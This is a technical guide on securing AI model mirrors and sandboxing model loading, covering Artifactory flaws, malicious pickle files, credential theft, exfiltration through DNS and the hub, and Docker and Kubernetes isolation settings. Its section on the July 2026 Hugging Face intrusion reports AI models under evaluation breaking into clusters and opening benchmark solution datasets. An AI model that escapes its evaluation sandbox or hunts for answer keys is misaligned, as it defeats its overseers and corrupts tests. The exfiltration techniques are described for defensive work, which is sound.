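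Both pages name 3.10.0 as the fixed version, but OSV also lists a later development build, 3.10.1.dev0, as affected by the first flaw, so the final release of 3.10.1 or anything newer is the cautious choice. An insider could have exploited the overwriting flaw, since an intern's account or a token left in a notebook would have been enough to replace the company's production model.

### Matching replies to weaknesses

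| Weakness | Reply | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers become administrators over the network | Keep the server off the internet; patch within days; then revoke tokens and replace keys | Machines inside the network can still reach the server |
| Anonymous or ordinary users change files or records | Disable anonymous access; let only the intake process write | Flaws that bypass these settings |
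| The proxy contacts addresses it shouldn't | Fetch and serve from separate servers | The fetching server is still exposed |
| Uploads go to a stranger's storage | Name the storage explicitly and update the upload library | Other unsafe defaults |
| The mirror delivers altered files, for whatever reason | Have clients check digests or signatures held elsewhere | Theft and deletion |

Keeping the server off the internet would have stopped the mass scanning, but exploiting CVE-2026-82329 took only a network connection to the server, which every machine that loads models from the mirror has. The Stack warns that an attacker who already has a foothold elsewhere in the network can exploit such flaws. A malicious model could provide that foothold: code that ran on one engineer's laptop during loading could have taken over the mirror, and through it every other system that loads models. An internal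 Artifactory server therefore needs patches as quickly as a public one. When an upgrade has to wait, a vendor's workaround can protect the server in the meantime. JFrog's workaround for this flaw was to add a key to the settings and restart.

An organisation can separate fetching from serving by running two servers. The first can reach the hub and passes what it downloads to the intake process. The second holds only approved models in local repositories, has no route to the internet and accepts uploads only from the intake process. Laptops and production servers can contact only the second. An attacker who takes over the fetching server can tamper with models waiting for approval but not with those already approved. An attacker who takes over the serving server has no direct way to send stolen data out. The organisation loses the convenience of a pull-through cache.

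Splitting read and write rights limits what a stolen token can do. Loading machines need read-only tokens, and the one account that can write should exist only on the intake machine. After the July episode, JFrog advised assuming that any accessible resource will be found and used, and gave a forgotten upload credential as its example. Banning overwrites of published models also protects against ordinary users, but an attacker with administrator rights can lift the ban.

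### Checking files without trusting the mirror

Suppose an attacker has taken over the mirror and replaced the weights of `example-lab/ticket-sorter`, the invented model from the intake example. The intake team recorded a digest for each file when it approved the model. It keeps the list in the Git repository that holds the deployment settings, which is on a different system with different administrators. When a production server starts, a short script downloads the model into an empty folder, computes the digests and compares them with the list. The digest of the weights doesn't match, so the script stops before the loading library opens any file.

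The script also has to stop if it finds a file that isn't on the list. Otherwise the attacker could leave the approved files unchanged and add a Python file for a flawed loader to run. At one gigabyte a second, checking a 70-gigabyte model adds 70 seconds to each start.

A signed list can stay on the mirror, because an attacker can't sign a changed list without the private key. That key has to be kept where credentials stored on the mirror don't give access to it, and clients have to get the verification key from a source other than the mirror. Clients also have to check which model and version the signature covers, because an attacker could deliver an older approved version with a known fault, or a different approved model under the same name. An exact digest in the deployment settings rules out both substitutions.

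The mirror may also supply the software that performs the check. If the server installs its checking script or `transformers` from the same Artifactory, or starts from a container image stored there, the attacker can replace the script with one that accepts everything. In SC Media's *JFrog Artifactory flaw exploited days after patch release*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck recommends that production settings identify each container image by its digest, and that the cluster verify the image's signature and record of origin before starting it. This also protects the checking script and the loading library if the image contains them.

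Cloud services can make it harder to check a model's digest before loading it. In the Vertex AI case, Google's ready-made serving container opened the model file as soon as it started, so a customer who wanted to compare digests first would have needed their own container.

Digests don't stop an attacker from copying a company's private models or deleting them from the mirror. A second copy in separate storage, under different credentials, protects against deletion. To limit theft, a company can give each system read access only to the models it uses, though an attacker with administrator rights can still copy everything on the server.

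## What does a mirror cost, and when is a direct pull good enough?

A mirror greatly reduces internet traffic and needs fairly little storage. Most of its cost is staff time, because people have to run the server, review models and keep the collection current while their colleagues wait for approvals. Whether a mirror is worthwhile depends on how many machines load models and how much harm a missing or malicious model would do.

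### A 70-gigabyte model on 200 machines

Suppose a company runs a 70 GB language model on 200 machines. If each machine downloads it from the hub, 14 terabytes cross the company's internet connection. On a 10-gigabit line with no other traffic, this takes just over three hours. With a mirror, the model crosses the line once, in about a minute, and the mirror distributes it over the internal network. The machines may not get the model any sooner, though, because a mirror with a single 10-gigabit network connection also needs three hours to send 14 terabytes. With a 100-gigabit connection, it needs about 19 minutes.

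Now suppose the publisher releases a new version every month. JFrog gives the example of a fine-tune that changes 2 per cent of a 50 GB model. Git LFS stores and transfers all 50 GB again, while Xet stores and transfers only the changed chunks. At the same rate, each update of the 70 GB model would contain 1.4 GB of new data. The table covers twelve versions in a year, each installed on every machine.

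| Method | Internet traffic per update | Internet traffic per year | Mirror storage after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, whole files | 14 TB | 168 TB | None |
| Direct, with chunks | About 12 TB | About 146 TB | None |
| Mirror, whole files | 70 GB | 840 GB | 840 GB |
| Mirror, with chunks | 1.4 GB | About 85 GB | About 85 GB |

Reusing chunks saves little when machines download directly from the hub, because each machine keeps at most 10 GB of chunks and so has to fetch about 60 GB again for every update.

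The last row is a best case. A 64-kilobyte chunk holds about 32,000 weights at the usual 16 bits each. If fine-tuning changes 2 per cent of the weights and those weights are scattered evenly, practically every chunk contains a changed weight and Xet saves nothing. The savings are large when fine-tuning leaves whole layers unchanged, or when the publisher only corrects the chat template inside a GGUF file.

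It is also unclear how much space Artifactory saves. JFrog advertises deduplication of chunks, but says in the same article that Artifactory's storage engine deduplicates whole files. When JFrog announced Xet support, only remote repositories had it, with local ones to follow within weeks. Hugging Face, which is developing a competing product, says Artifactory's Xet support has limitations, according to *Hugging Face on JFrog Artifactory*, Plushcap's summary of a Hugging Face guide. An administrator can measure the saving by pulling two versions of a model through the cache and checking how much disk space the second one adds.

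Even without deduplication, a year of versions takes 840 GB, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Fifty such models would take 42 TB, which needs some planning. Traffic may cost less than the table suggests, since cloud providers generally don't charge for incoming data. But if the 200 machines lose their local disks at each restart and restart weekly, they download 728 TB a year even if the model never changes. A mirror or a shared disk solves that problem.

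### Rate limits

Hugging Face limits how many requests a user can make in five minutes. According to its *Hub Rate limits*, as of September 2025 a user who isn't logged in gets 3,000 file-download requests per IP address, and a free account gets 5,000. Members of paying organisations get between 20,000 and 100,000 each, or 500,000 on the Enterprise Plus plan if the organisation has registered its IP addresses.

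If the 70 GB model has 20 files and each machine makes one request per file, 200 machines make 4,000 requests. Office and cloud networks often send all their traffic through one address, so without an access token the machines would exceed the limit of 3,000 and some downloads would fail. With a token from one free account they would stay within the limit, unless the client made two requests per file. Hugging Face says a missing token is the most common reason for these errors, so a company should check that its machines use one before it buys a mirror or a larger plan.

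A mirror answers most requests from its own copies, so fewer reach the hub. It can still hit the hub's rate limit if it checks the hub every time a machine requests `main`. Pinned commits avoid those checks. JFrog says the usual cause of rate-limit errors is a personal token in the mirror's settings, which has one person's limit and stops working when that person leaves. According to Plushcap, Hugging Face's own guide recommends the Enterprise Plus plan. A token that belongs to the organisation keeps working when staff leave, and Hugging Face says its paid service accounts, which provide such tokens, don't use a seat.

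### Changes that break the mirror

A company that runs a mirror has to keep up with changes by both the hub and the mirror's vendor. According to *Download via Xet*, Hugging Face added one new storage address to the download path in February 2025 and two more that April, before the July 2026 changes to its list. Each addition could break downloads through a firewall that allows only an exact list of addresses. The Xet part of the client also makes its own connections, so it may ignore a proxy that a developer has configured only in Python.

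Artifactory has changed how it stores Hugging Face models at least twice. In early 2024, customers had to upload their test-phase models again before Hugging Face's software could access them (Hen, 2024, *ARTIFACTORY*). Artifactory also had to download cached models from the hub again. Customers faced another layout change by June 2026. JFrog says this migration takes one administrative action, with no downtime or new downloads. A team that admits models by hand should still test such a change on a copy, because a failed migration may force it to repeat months of uploads.

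### Staff time and waiting

Suppose an organisation uses 50 models, takes in four versions of each per year and spends two hours on each review. The reviews would take 400 hours, more than a fifth of one person's working year. If scripts can approve three quarters of the versions, manual review falls to 100 hours. Patching the server and fixing failed downloads take additional time.

Other people's waiting time can be a larger burden. JFrog (2026) commissioned a survey of 1,508 IT professionals at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Half said that developers typically wait a week or longer for approval of a new open-source package, down from 68 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting waits of two weeks or longer fell from 41 to 23 per cent. JFrog suggests that automation, which it sells, explains the improvement, but the survey doesn't test this. The figures are for software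 packages, so they are only a rough guide to waiting times for models.

A hold period doesn't have to add to the review time, because reviewers can work during it. With a seven-day hold, the requester then waits seven days in total, but the wait can easily reach two weeks if reviewers start only when the hold ends.

### Keeping the copies current

Like a pinned commit, a mirrored copy misses the publisher's fixes until someone admits the new version.

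The risk is greater for model-loading software, which many organisations get from the same server. An approval process that takes weeks can leave a known flaw in `transformers` open for weeks. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) says critical flaws in AI packages stay unpatched even when fixes exist. In an article on the Cloud Security Alliance site, Orca reports that 50.1 per cent of its alerts about AI packages now concern a flaw with a public exploit, up from 0.2 per cent in its 2024 report. Orca sells security scanning, and because it counts alerts, one new exploit for a widely installed package could change the figure a lot. Even so, waiting to update a loader is riskier than it was two years ago.

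A weekly script can compare each approved model with its source on the hub. What happens next depends on what the script finds:

- **Only the README has changed.** The script records this and does nothing else.
- **The template, tokenizer or configuration has changed.** A person reads the differences, usually a few lines.
- **The weights or Python files have changed.** The new version goes through the full intake process.
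- **The repository is gone.** A person finds out why the same day. The publisher may have tidied up, in which case the mirror should keep its copy, or Hugging Face may have removed malware.

Until someone has looked into a missing repository, the script can block new downloads of the model, but it shouldn't delete the copy.

To handle withdrawals, Microsoft's *Secure Software Supply Chain Framework Practices* recommends an inventory of which projects use which open-source components, and the same kind of list works for models. Recording an owner and an expiry date with each approval also helps. After that date, the mirror can refuse new downloads without interrupting systems that already run the model.

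### Going around the mirror

An engineer who can't get a model through the mirror can download it at home, or on a laptop connected to a phone. The organisation then has no record of the model, and the laptop probably holds more passwords than a server would.

I found no...

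## What can a malicious model file reach when it is loaded?

A malicious model may get past an organisation's intake checks, or an engineer may load one without using the mirror. The harm it does then depends mostly on the machine that loads it. Operating systems give permissions to a process as a whole, so code that runs during loading has the same rights as the process that loads the model, whether the code comes from `transformers` or a stranger's repository. If the process can open a file, query a database or delete a folder, the malicious code can too.

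Code that runs when a malicious model file is loaded can read, change or contact anything that the loading process can. This includes the process's memory, where a running service may keep customers' messages or passwords that are not stored on disk. An ordinary user's process can't normally read other users' files, and a process in a container can read only the container's files and any folders that an administrator has attached. Attackers can sometimes get past these limits through a flaw in the operating system, but they may not need to if the process already holds powerful credentials.

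### Credentials

Stolen credentials are often more useful to an attacker than stolen files, because they keep working after the loading process ends, usually from any computer.

The easiest secrets to collect are in environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts. Administrators often use them to give a service its database password or cloud key, and `HF_TOKEN`, the token for the hub or the mirror, is one of them. Any code in the process can read them all. Deleting them just before loading may not help, because if the loading script runs as the same user as the container's first process, code in the model file can still recover them from that process. According to ThreatRoundup, the fake Llama model that JFrog's researchers found in November 2026 also read the first process's variables.

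Command-line tools save logins in files so that users don't have to retype them. Security Arsenal, a security company, lists Hugging Face's token file, the secrets of automated build systems and notebooks among the places that hold hub tokens. A thief with a read token can access an organisation's private models. A write token is worse, because the thief can use it to replace the organisation's published models and so attack its users. Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA* describes an example that Hugging Face published for its new monitoring service, in which someone used one token from two suspicious addresses to view 60 private repositories and copy 22 of them before the token was cut off.

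Cloud servers can also provide credentials that are not stored in a file. Cloud providers run a metadata service for each virtual machine, a small web server at a fixed internal address that answers requests from that machine. Programs can request the machine's name and region, as well as temporary credentials for the cloud role that administrators have attached to the machine, so they don't need to store a permanent key on disk. The service requires no password, since only programs on the machine should be able to contact it.

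Code from a malicious model can request credentials from the cloud metadata service, just as other programs on the machine can. Amazon's newer version of the service requires programs to fetch a session token first. This stops some attacks in which an outsider tricks a web server into passing on a request, but code on the machine can make both requests. The credentials expire within hours, though the code can request new ones as long as it runs. They grant the permissions of the machine's role, which may allow reading one storage bucket or every bucket in the account. Code in a container can often reach the metadata service of the host server, whose role usually permits more than the container needs.

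Many companies run containers with Kubernetes, which distributes them across a cluster of servers called nodes. Containers run on each node in small groups called pods. By default, Kubernetes gives every pod a file containing a token for a service account, which is an identity for programs. The pod can use the token to send requests to the system that controls the cluster. A new service account can do almost nothing, so the token is often harmless. It becomes dangerous when someone has given the account extra permissions, perhaps to get a job working quickly. If the account can read the cluster's stored secrets, an attacker with the token can read every password among them. If it can create pods, the attacker may be able to take over a node, unless the cluster rejects pods that request access to the node's own files.

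The keys that sign tokens are more valuable to an attacker than the tokens. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) points out that a stolen signing key, unlike a stolen token, doesn't expire. Whoever holds the key can issue new tokens until somebody replaces it.

### Network

A malicious model file can be tiny if the machine that loads it has internet access, because the file can download the rest of the attack. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files that one account uploaded to Hugging Face. Two of them, at 495 bytes each, contained a command that downloaded a script and ran it. A third downloaded its main program from the same Hugging Face account. That program let the attacker control the machine remotely through a server hidden behind a Cloudflare service.

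Without internet access, the code in these files would still have run, but it could not have downloaded anything or let an attacker take control. A firewall that allowed only Hugging Face would have blocked connections from the first two files. The third could have downloaded its program, but the program could not have contacted its controlling server and would have remained on the machine without instructions.

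A machine with nothing worth stealing can still serve as a base for attacking others. Before the OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they set up a base on Modal, a cloud computing platform, where a customer had left a service open to the public. Fortune (2026) reports that Modal's own systems were not compromised. Anyone who runs an isolated machine with open internet access therefore risks appearing responsible for an attack that someone else launches from it.

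Administrators who block internet connections often leave DNS working. DNS is the system that translates names such as `huggingface.co` into numeric addresses. A company's DNS server passes lookups it can't answer to other servers, and eventually to one run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive text that a program puts into a lookup for that domain, even if the program can't connect to the internet. A name can have at most 253 characters, which is enough for most access keys. Open DNS exposes credentials much more than weights, because sending out a 70 GB model at 150 bytes a lookup would take more than 450 million lookups.

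Even strict firewalls usually allow connections to a few hosts, such as the model hub, a package index and a log collection service. Attackers can send data out through one of these hosts if outsiders can store data there and read it later.

### Services inside the network

Code on an internal machine can also contact systems that can't be reached from the internet. Some of them accept any connection from inside the network without a password, because their administrators relied on the firewall to block outsiders.

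- **Databases and message systems.** The second fake model in the November case looked for the settings of PostgreSQL, a database, Redis, which keeps data in memory for fast access, and NATS, which passes messages between programs. ThreatRoundup's account adds that this list, with a particular folder of models, resembles the layout of one specific model-serving platform. The attacker may have had a target in mind.
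- **Training storage.** Machines that train or test models often have write access to shared disks with datasets and saved checkpoints. Code from one bad model could copy private data there, or alter a checkpoint that a colleague will continue to train next week.
- **Other workloads.** Several services may share one GPU server and one folder of downloaded models. If the code can write to that folder, it can change the files of an approved model, and the next service to load that model may run the altered files. Deleting the malicious model doesn't repair them.
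- **The registry.** A token that can upload to the mirror lets the code replace models for the whole organisation. With a read-only token, it can still copy every private model that the token covers.

### A laptop and a GPU server

A data scientist who tries out a model in a notebook usually runs it under the same account they use for email, source code and the company's cloud. A GPU server in a cluster runs under a service account, so a malicious model file loaded there can reach different things.

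| | Data scientist's laptop | GPU server in a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Saved credentials | Browser passwords and sessions, SSH keys, cloud logins, hub and source-code tokens | Environment variables, service-account token, mirror token |
| Cloud credentials | The person's own, often broad | Those of the machine's role, through the metadata service |
| Private data | Documents, notebooks, samples of company data | Users' messages in memory, private weights, shared storage |
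| Network | Open internet, home network, company network over a VPN | Internal services, other nodes, often the internet too |
| How long the code can stay | Indefinitely, if it can start itself at each login | Until someone replaces the container, or longer if it reaches the node or a shared disk |

A malicious model would run with the permissions of the person who loaded it. Satou's analysis for JFrog, *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (2026), describes what a malicious JavaScript package from April 2026 could reach on a laptop with the same permissions and no administrator rights. The package could read and write any file that the user could, and search for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, browser data, command histories and environment variables. It also copied the clipboard and recorded keystrokes.

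The program could also close the browser and delete its saved sessions, so that the user had to log in again while it recorded the typing. It could therefore capture passwords the user had never saved on the laptop. It also set itself to start again later on Windows, macOS and Linux, so it remained after the user uninstalled the package it came in. Satou advises victims to treat the whole machine as compromised and replace every secret on it.

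The fake Llama model's program was built for GPU servers, which normally have no browser and no one typing on them. It collected environment variables and any Kubernetes token, then recorded details of the host, its running processes, attached storage, network routes and GPUs. These details help an attacker decide which systems to target next. Security Arsenal warns that GPU servers often have broad access to internal networks and little security monitoring, though it gives no figures.

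Trying out unknown models on a laptop is often riskier than loading models on a production server. One person's login may give access to dozens of systems, and that person may load several new models in a week, while a production server usually loads the same few. But the server is the greater risk if its role can administer the cloud account. An organisation can compare the risks by listing what the credentials permit in each place where models load. Machines usually have more permissions than their owners expect, because permissions tend to accumulate and few people remove them.

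### The same shell on Vertex AI and Azure

In their takeover tests, Saraf and Balassiano used the same method on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. It gave them a command line confined to a container on Vertex AI, but on Azure the command line had the permissions of the endpoint, the service that answers requests to the model. They describe this access as an initial access point into the user's Azure environment.

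On Azure, the damage would therefore depend on what the customer had allowed the endpoint to do. An attacker would gain little from an endpoint that could only read its own model files, but if the endpoint could also read a storage account full of customer records, the attacker could read all those records too. Saraf and Balassiano don't list the permissions they obtained, so their tests don't establish how far an attacker could have gone on either platform.

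The Google result is also less reassuring given Hadad's later test of model uploads, in which code on a Vertex AI serving machine obtained a token that could read model files from other deployments. A container with limited access to a customer's project may still be able to use the cloud provider's own credentials. Customers can restrict the identity they assign to an endpoint, but they usually can't inspect or change the provider's part of the machine.

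### From one worker to several clusters

The best-documented example of what a malicious file can reach is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which used a dataset instead of a model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes two ways the dataset ran code on a processing worker: through a loader that accepted remote code, and through a template in a configuration file. Model repositories can also contain remote code and templates.

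The worker processed files that strangers had uploaded. From there, the intruder gained access to the underlying node, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, describes this as a conventional intrusion path. According to trackr.live, nearly every step after the first used credentials or permissions that Hugging Face's systems already accepted. These included a role that could create pods anywhere in a cluster and a stored administrator credential shared by several clusters. The intruder used that credential to become administrator of two clusters within one second.

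Fixing the flaw that let the dataset run code would have stopped this attack, but it would have left the credentials in place for the next one. Separating two clusters gives little protection if they share an administrator credential, however well each is configured.

The intruder took much less than it could reach. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, it opened five datasets with solutions to two tests of hacking skill, ExploitGym and CyberGym, and read an internal database without changing it. It also gained write access to source code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits, and its published packages and container images matched their expected digests. These findings come from Hugging Face's own investigation, and noze noted that no outside forensic review had confirmed them.

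The intruder was a group of AI models under evaluation, apparently searching for test answers. That goal probably did more than any barrier to keep the loss small. A criminal with the same access could have looked for customers' private models or tried to change popular public ones.

Hugging Face responded in several ways:

- It closed the two routes by which datasets could run code.
- It removed the intruder from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised nodes.
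- It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution.
- It tightened its admission controls, the rules that decide which pods a cluster will start.
- It changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.
- It blocked pods throughout the cluster from reaching the metadata service, as noze reports from the company's later timeline.

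The admission controls and the metadata block limit reach, so they also help against an attack that arrives through another flaw. The other measures on the list close the original entry point, repair damage or speed up the response. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists three measures that worked: large-scale credential replacement, using AI to reconstruct the attack timeline, and immutable infrastructure, which means replacing servers instead of repairing them in place. Replacing credentials is much easier if an organisation already knows which ones each machine holds. It needs to make that inventory before an incident, because an intruder can use a stolen key while staff are still looking for the places that accept it.

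cloudmagazin (2026) draws the broader lesson that a worker running third-party code must never hold credentials for a whole cluster. It recommends identities that expire quickly and cover only one task. The same rule fits a machine that loads models from a public hub. If such a machine needs to read one model and write its results to one folder, its identity should permit those two actions. Code from a malicious model could then still copy the model or spoil the results, but it couldn't use that identity to enter another cluster.

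Since July, Hugging Face has also introduced Nightwatch, the monitoring service for which it published the stolen-token example. Nightwatch monitors a company's activity on the hub and sends alerts, for instance when someone uses an account from two distant places within minutes. Clubic reports that it is a paid service for Enterprise customers. It can reveal the theft of a hub token, but it doesn't detect what a thief does with a database password taken from the same machine.

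### The hub as an exit

A common firewall rule for machines that load models blocks the whole internet except Hugging Face, which stops malware that needs its own server. The fake models in JFrog's November case got around this rule because they had no server of their own. ThreatRoundup reports that their program came with a write token for the attacker's Hugging Face repository and saved the stolen data there as a new file.

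A firewall that filters only by host name can't distinguish this upload from any other connection to the site that supplied the model. Giving the loading machine a read-only token, or no token, doesn't prevent the upload either, because the program uses the attacker's token. Hugging Face accepts the upload as a user adding a file to their own repository.

The method worked at least once. Fourteen seconds after the first fake model was uploaded, its program ran on the AI agent's own machine and published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. JFrog found no other victim, so the case shows that a fake model's program can get secrets off a machine, but not that anyone has profited from it.

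Attackers also stored data on the hub in two earlier cases in 2026. The JavaScript malware from April could pack any file or folder on the victim's computer into an archive and upload it to a private Hugging Face dataset. The attacker's own server then had to send only short instructions, while the large transfers went to a site with a good reputation. A victim can't inspect a private dataset in someone else's account, so finding out what was taken may require help from Hugging Face. In July, the intruder at Hugging Face left files in two public repositories there, and HiddenLayer could later download and study them without logging in. Other people may therefore also get data that an attacker leaves in a public repository.

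The hub is suited to sending out stolen data because people routinely upload very large files to it. A private 70 GB model would take a little over nine minutes to upload over a one-gigabit connection, and that amount of traffic would look normal for a company that publishes models.

ThreatRoundup advises letting model-loading servers download from Hugging Face while blocking their uploads at a proxy, a server that passes on their web requests. Uploads and downloads go to the same host, so the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to tell them apart, which an ordinary firewall can't do. The suggested rule also blocks only the address for adding files to model repositories. It would have missed the April malware, which uploaded to datasets, and it doesn't cover uploads made with Git. A safer rule allows only the requests that downloads need.

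Hugging Face's login rule for the registered addresses of Enterprise Plus customers should also reject an outsider's write token. It would not stop malicious code from using a stolen employee token to upload files to a repository in the company's own organisation, where the attacker could download them with the same token.

If a firewall allows traffic to the hub without any such filter, code in a malicious model file could send data out through the hub. This matters only if the loading process has data to send, which on a data scientist's laptop may include everything that person can open.

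## How is the loading step isolated, and what gets through?

Loading a model requires files, memory and processor time, but no password, cloud identity or internet connection, so an organisation can load models in an environment that has none of these. Downloading a model requires a network connection and usually a token, and adding one to the registry requires an upload credential. If separate processes handle downloading, loading and uploading, malicious code that runs when a model is loaded has no credentials to steal.

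### Fetcher, loader and checker

Take `example-lab/ticket-sorter` again, the invented model whose weights are in a pickle file. The intake script starts three processes, one after another.

The fetcher downloads the repository at a fixed commit and records a digest for every file. It can contact the mirror or the hub and may hold a read-only token. It handles the files only as bytes, and its container has neither PyTorch nor `transformers` installed, so it can't load a model even by mistake.

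The loader starts in a new sandbox for each model, with no token and no network. It can read the downloaded files and write to one empty output folder. It converts the weights from pickle to safetensors, and any hostile code in the pickle runs inside the sandbox. The sandbox is deleted when the loader finishes.

The checker starts after the loader exits. It reads the output folder, runs no code from the repository and decides whether the file may leave.

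Code in the pickle had full control of the output folder, so the checker has to treat everything in it as hostile. The folder might hold a pickle renamed `model.safetensors`, an extra Python file, or a symbolic link that could make a later step copy a file from elsewhere on the disk. The checker therefore rejects the folder unless it contains only one ordinary file with the expected name. It then reads the list of tensors at the start of the file, confirms that they fill the rest of the file exactly, and checks their names and shapes against what the library's own code for this architecture expects.

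A file can pass these format checks and still be unsafe to load. CanSecWest's *AI Security at Scale*, a 2026 conference talk, describes how shapes and block sizes from a model file become memory addresses inside inference programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp. Values that are valid alone may together make the program read or write outside its memory. The checker should therefore also test values against each other, for example whether the table of token vectors has as many rows as the vocabulary size in the configuration.

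The checker writes a new `config.json` from a list of permitted fields instead of copying the publisher's. This drops `auto_map`, and it would have dropped the internal setting behind the `transformers` configuration flaw. The checker passes the digests to the intake script, which holds the upload credential. The process that reads the file shouldn't hold that credential, because even a careful parser can have a bug.

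The process takes little machine time. The fetcher writes the model, the loader reads and writes it, and the checker reads it. At one gigabyte a second, these four passes take a little under five minutes for a 70 GB model. An organisation that takes in 200 versions of that size a year would spend about 16 hours on them.

### A worked configuration

On a single machine, this Docker command starts the loader:

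```
docker run --rm \
  --runtime runsc \
  --network none \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=2g \
  --user 65534:65534 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 32g --cpus 8 --pids-limit 256 \
  -v /quarantine/ticket-sorter:/in:ro \
  -v /converted/ticket-sorter:/out \
  registry.internal/loader@sha256:DIGEST \
  python /opt/convert.py /in /out
```

In Kubernetes, a job and a network policy do the same work:

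```yaml
apiVersion: batch/v1
kind: Job
metadata:
  name: convert-ticket-sorter
  namespace: model-intake
spec:
  backoffLimit: 0
  activeDeadlineSeconds: 1800
  ttlSecondsAfterFinished: 600
  template:
    metadata:
      labels: {role: untrusted-loader}
    spec:
      restartPolicy: Never
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      nodeSelector: {pool: untrusted}
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
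      enableServiceLinks: false
      securityContext:
        runAsNonRoot: true
        runAsUser: 65534
        runAsGroup: 65534
        fsGroup: 65534
        seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}
      containers:
      - name: load
        image: registry.internal/loader@sha256:DIGEST
        command: ["python", "/opt/convert.py", "/in", "/out"]
        securityContext:
          allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
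          readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
          capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
        resources:
          limits: {cpu: "8", memory: 32Gi}
        volumeMounts:
        - {name: in, mountPath: /in, readOnly: true}
        - {name: out, mountPath: /out}
        - {name: tmp, mountPath: /tmp}
      volumes:
      - name: in
        persistentVolumeClaim: {claimName: ticket-sorter-in, readOnly: true}
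      - name: out
        persistentVolumeClaim: {claimName: ticket-sorter-out}
      - name: tmp
        emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 2Gi}
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: untrusted-loader-no-network
  namespace: model-intake
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {role: untrusted-loader}
  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
```

Each setting removes something that code in a model file could otherwise reach:

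| Reach removed | Docker | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Internet, internal services, DNS, cloud metadata service | `--network none` | `NetworkPolicy` that permits no traffic |
| Cluster token | Docker adds none | `automountServiceAccountToken: false` |
| Secrets and addresses in environment variables | No `-e` options | No `env` entries; `enableServiceLinks: false` |
| Other files on the host, shared model folders | Two `-v` folders only, the input read-only | Three volumes only: the read-only input, the output and an empty scratch folder |
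| A lasting foothold in the loader's own software | `--read-only`, `--rm` | `readOnlyRootFilesystem`, deletion after ten minutes |
| Administrator powers inside the container | `--user`, `--cap-drop ALL`, `no-new-privileges` | `runAsNonRoot`, `drop: ["ALL"]`, `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` |
| Most of the host's kernel | `--runtime runsc` | `runtimeClassName: gvisor` |
| The machine's memory and processors | `--memory`, `--cpus`, `--pids-limit` | `resources`, `activeDeadlineSeconds` |
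| The GPU driver | No `--gpus` option | No GPU request |

The options in the network rows block traffic in different ways. Docker's option leaves the container with only a loopback interface, for talking to itself. The Kubernetes policy leaves the network interface in place and relies on the cluster's network software to drop the traffic. Some network software doesn't enforce these policies, but Kubernetes still accepts them without an error. The policy may also fail to block traffic between a pod and its own node.

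`runsc` is gVisor's program for running containers, and an administrator has to install it first. The `nodeSelector` line sends the job to machines that run nothing else. Those machines' cloud role should allow little more than fetching the loader's image.

### Testing the sandbox with a harmless file

A team can test the settings by running a harmless Python file in place of the loader. The file tries the steps a data thief would take and records the results. It looks for a decoy key the team has left on the host, outside the two attached folders. It lists the names of its environment variables and checks for a cluster token. It also tries to connect to a small server the team runs, looks up a made-up name in a domain whose DNS logs the team can read, and requests the machine's region from the metadata service.

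The team should run the file twice. The first run uses an ordinary container with the network on and the decoy's folder attached, and every attempt should succeed. Without this run, a failure in the sandbox could mean only that the test has a typo. The second run uses the real settings, and every attempt should fail. The server and DNS logs are better evidence than the file's own notes, because a lookup can leave the network even if the reply never comes back, and the file would record that as a failure.

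A second decoy belongs in the input folder, where the loader can read it but should not be able to send it out. A cloud key with no permissions makes a good decoy, because administrators can set an alert for whenever anyone uses it.

The team has to run the Python file directly, because PyTorch might refuse to open a pickle containing the same code, and the sandbox would then go untested. The test is worth repeating after every upgrade of the cluster or its network software, but it checks only settings, so it can't reveal a flaw in the boundary itself.

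### Restricted loaders

The easiest boundary to set up is inside the loading library. In PyTorch, it is the `weights_only` setting, on by default since version 2.6, which limits the functions a pickle may call. The PyTorch *Security Policy* shipped with that version calls the setting secure as far as the developers know, but warns that it has a much larger attack surface than safetensors. The policy also describes PyTorch models as programs and recommends running untrusted ones in a sandbox.

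Two flaws in the setting justified the caution. The first, from April 2025, affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Version 2.6.0 fixed it, so the people most exposed were users of older versions who had switched the protection on by hand and trusted it. The second dates from January 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a crafted file could corrupt memory and possibly run code in every version before 2.10.0. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) traces this to missing checks on the pickle's instructions and on its description of the stored data. Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, reports a memory error that bypasses `weights_only`, which may be the same flaw.

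Code that gets past a restricted loader runs in the loader's process and can access everything that process can. Some programs don't use the restriction at all. The text-processing library flair switches off PyTorch's `weights_only` restriction because its own models need functions that the setting forbids. Cherny found that NVIDIA's NeMo framework ran a publisher's code without warning when a user imported a model. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a similar flaw in a popular image library, which version 1.0.26 fixed. A team that loads models through another library therefore can't rely on an up-to-date PyTorch alone.

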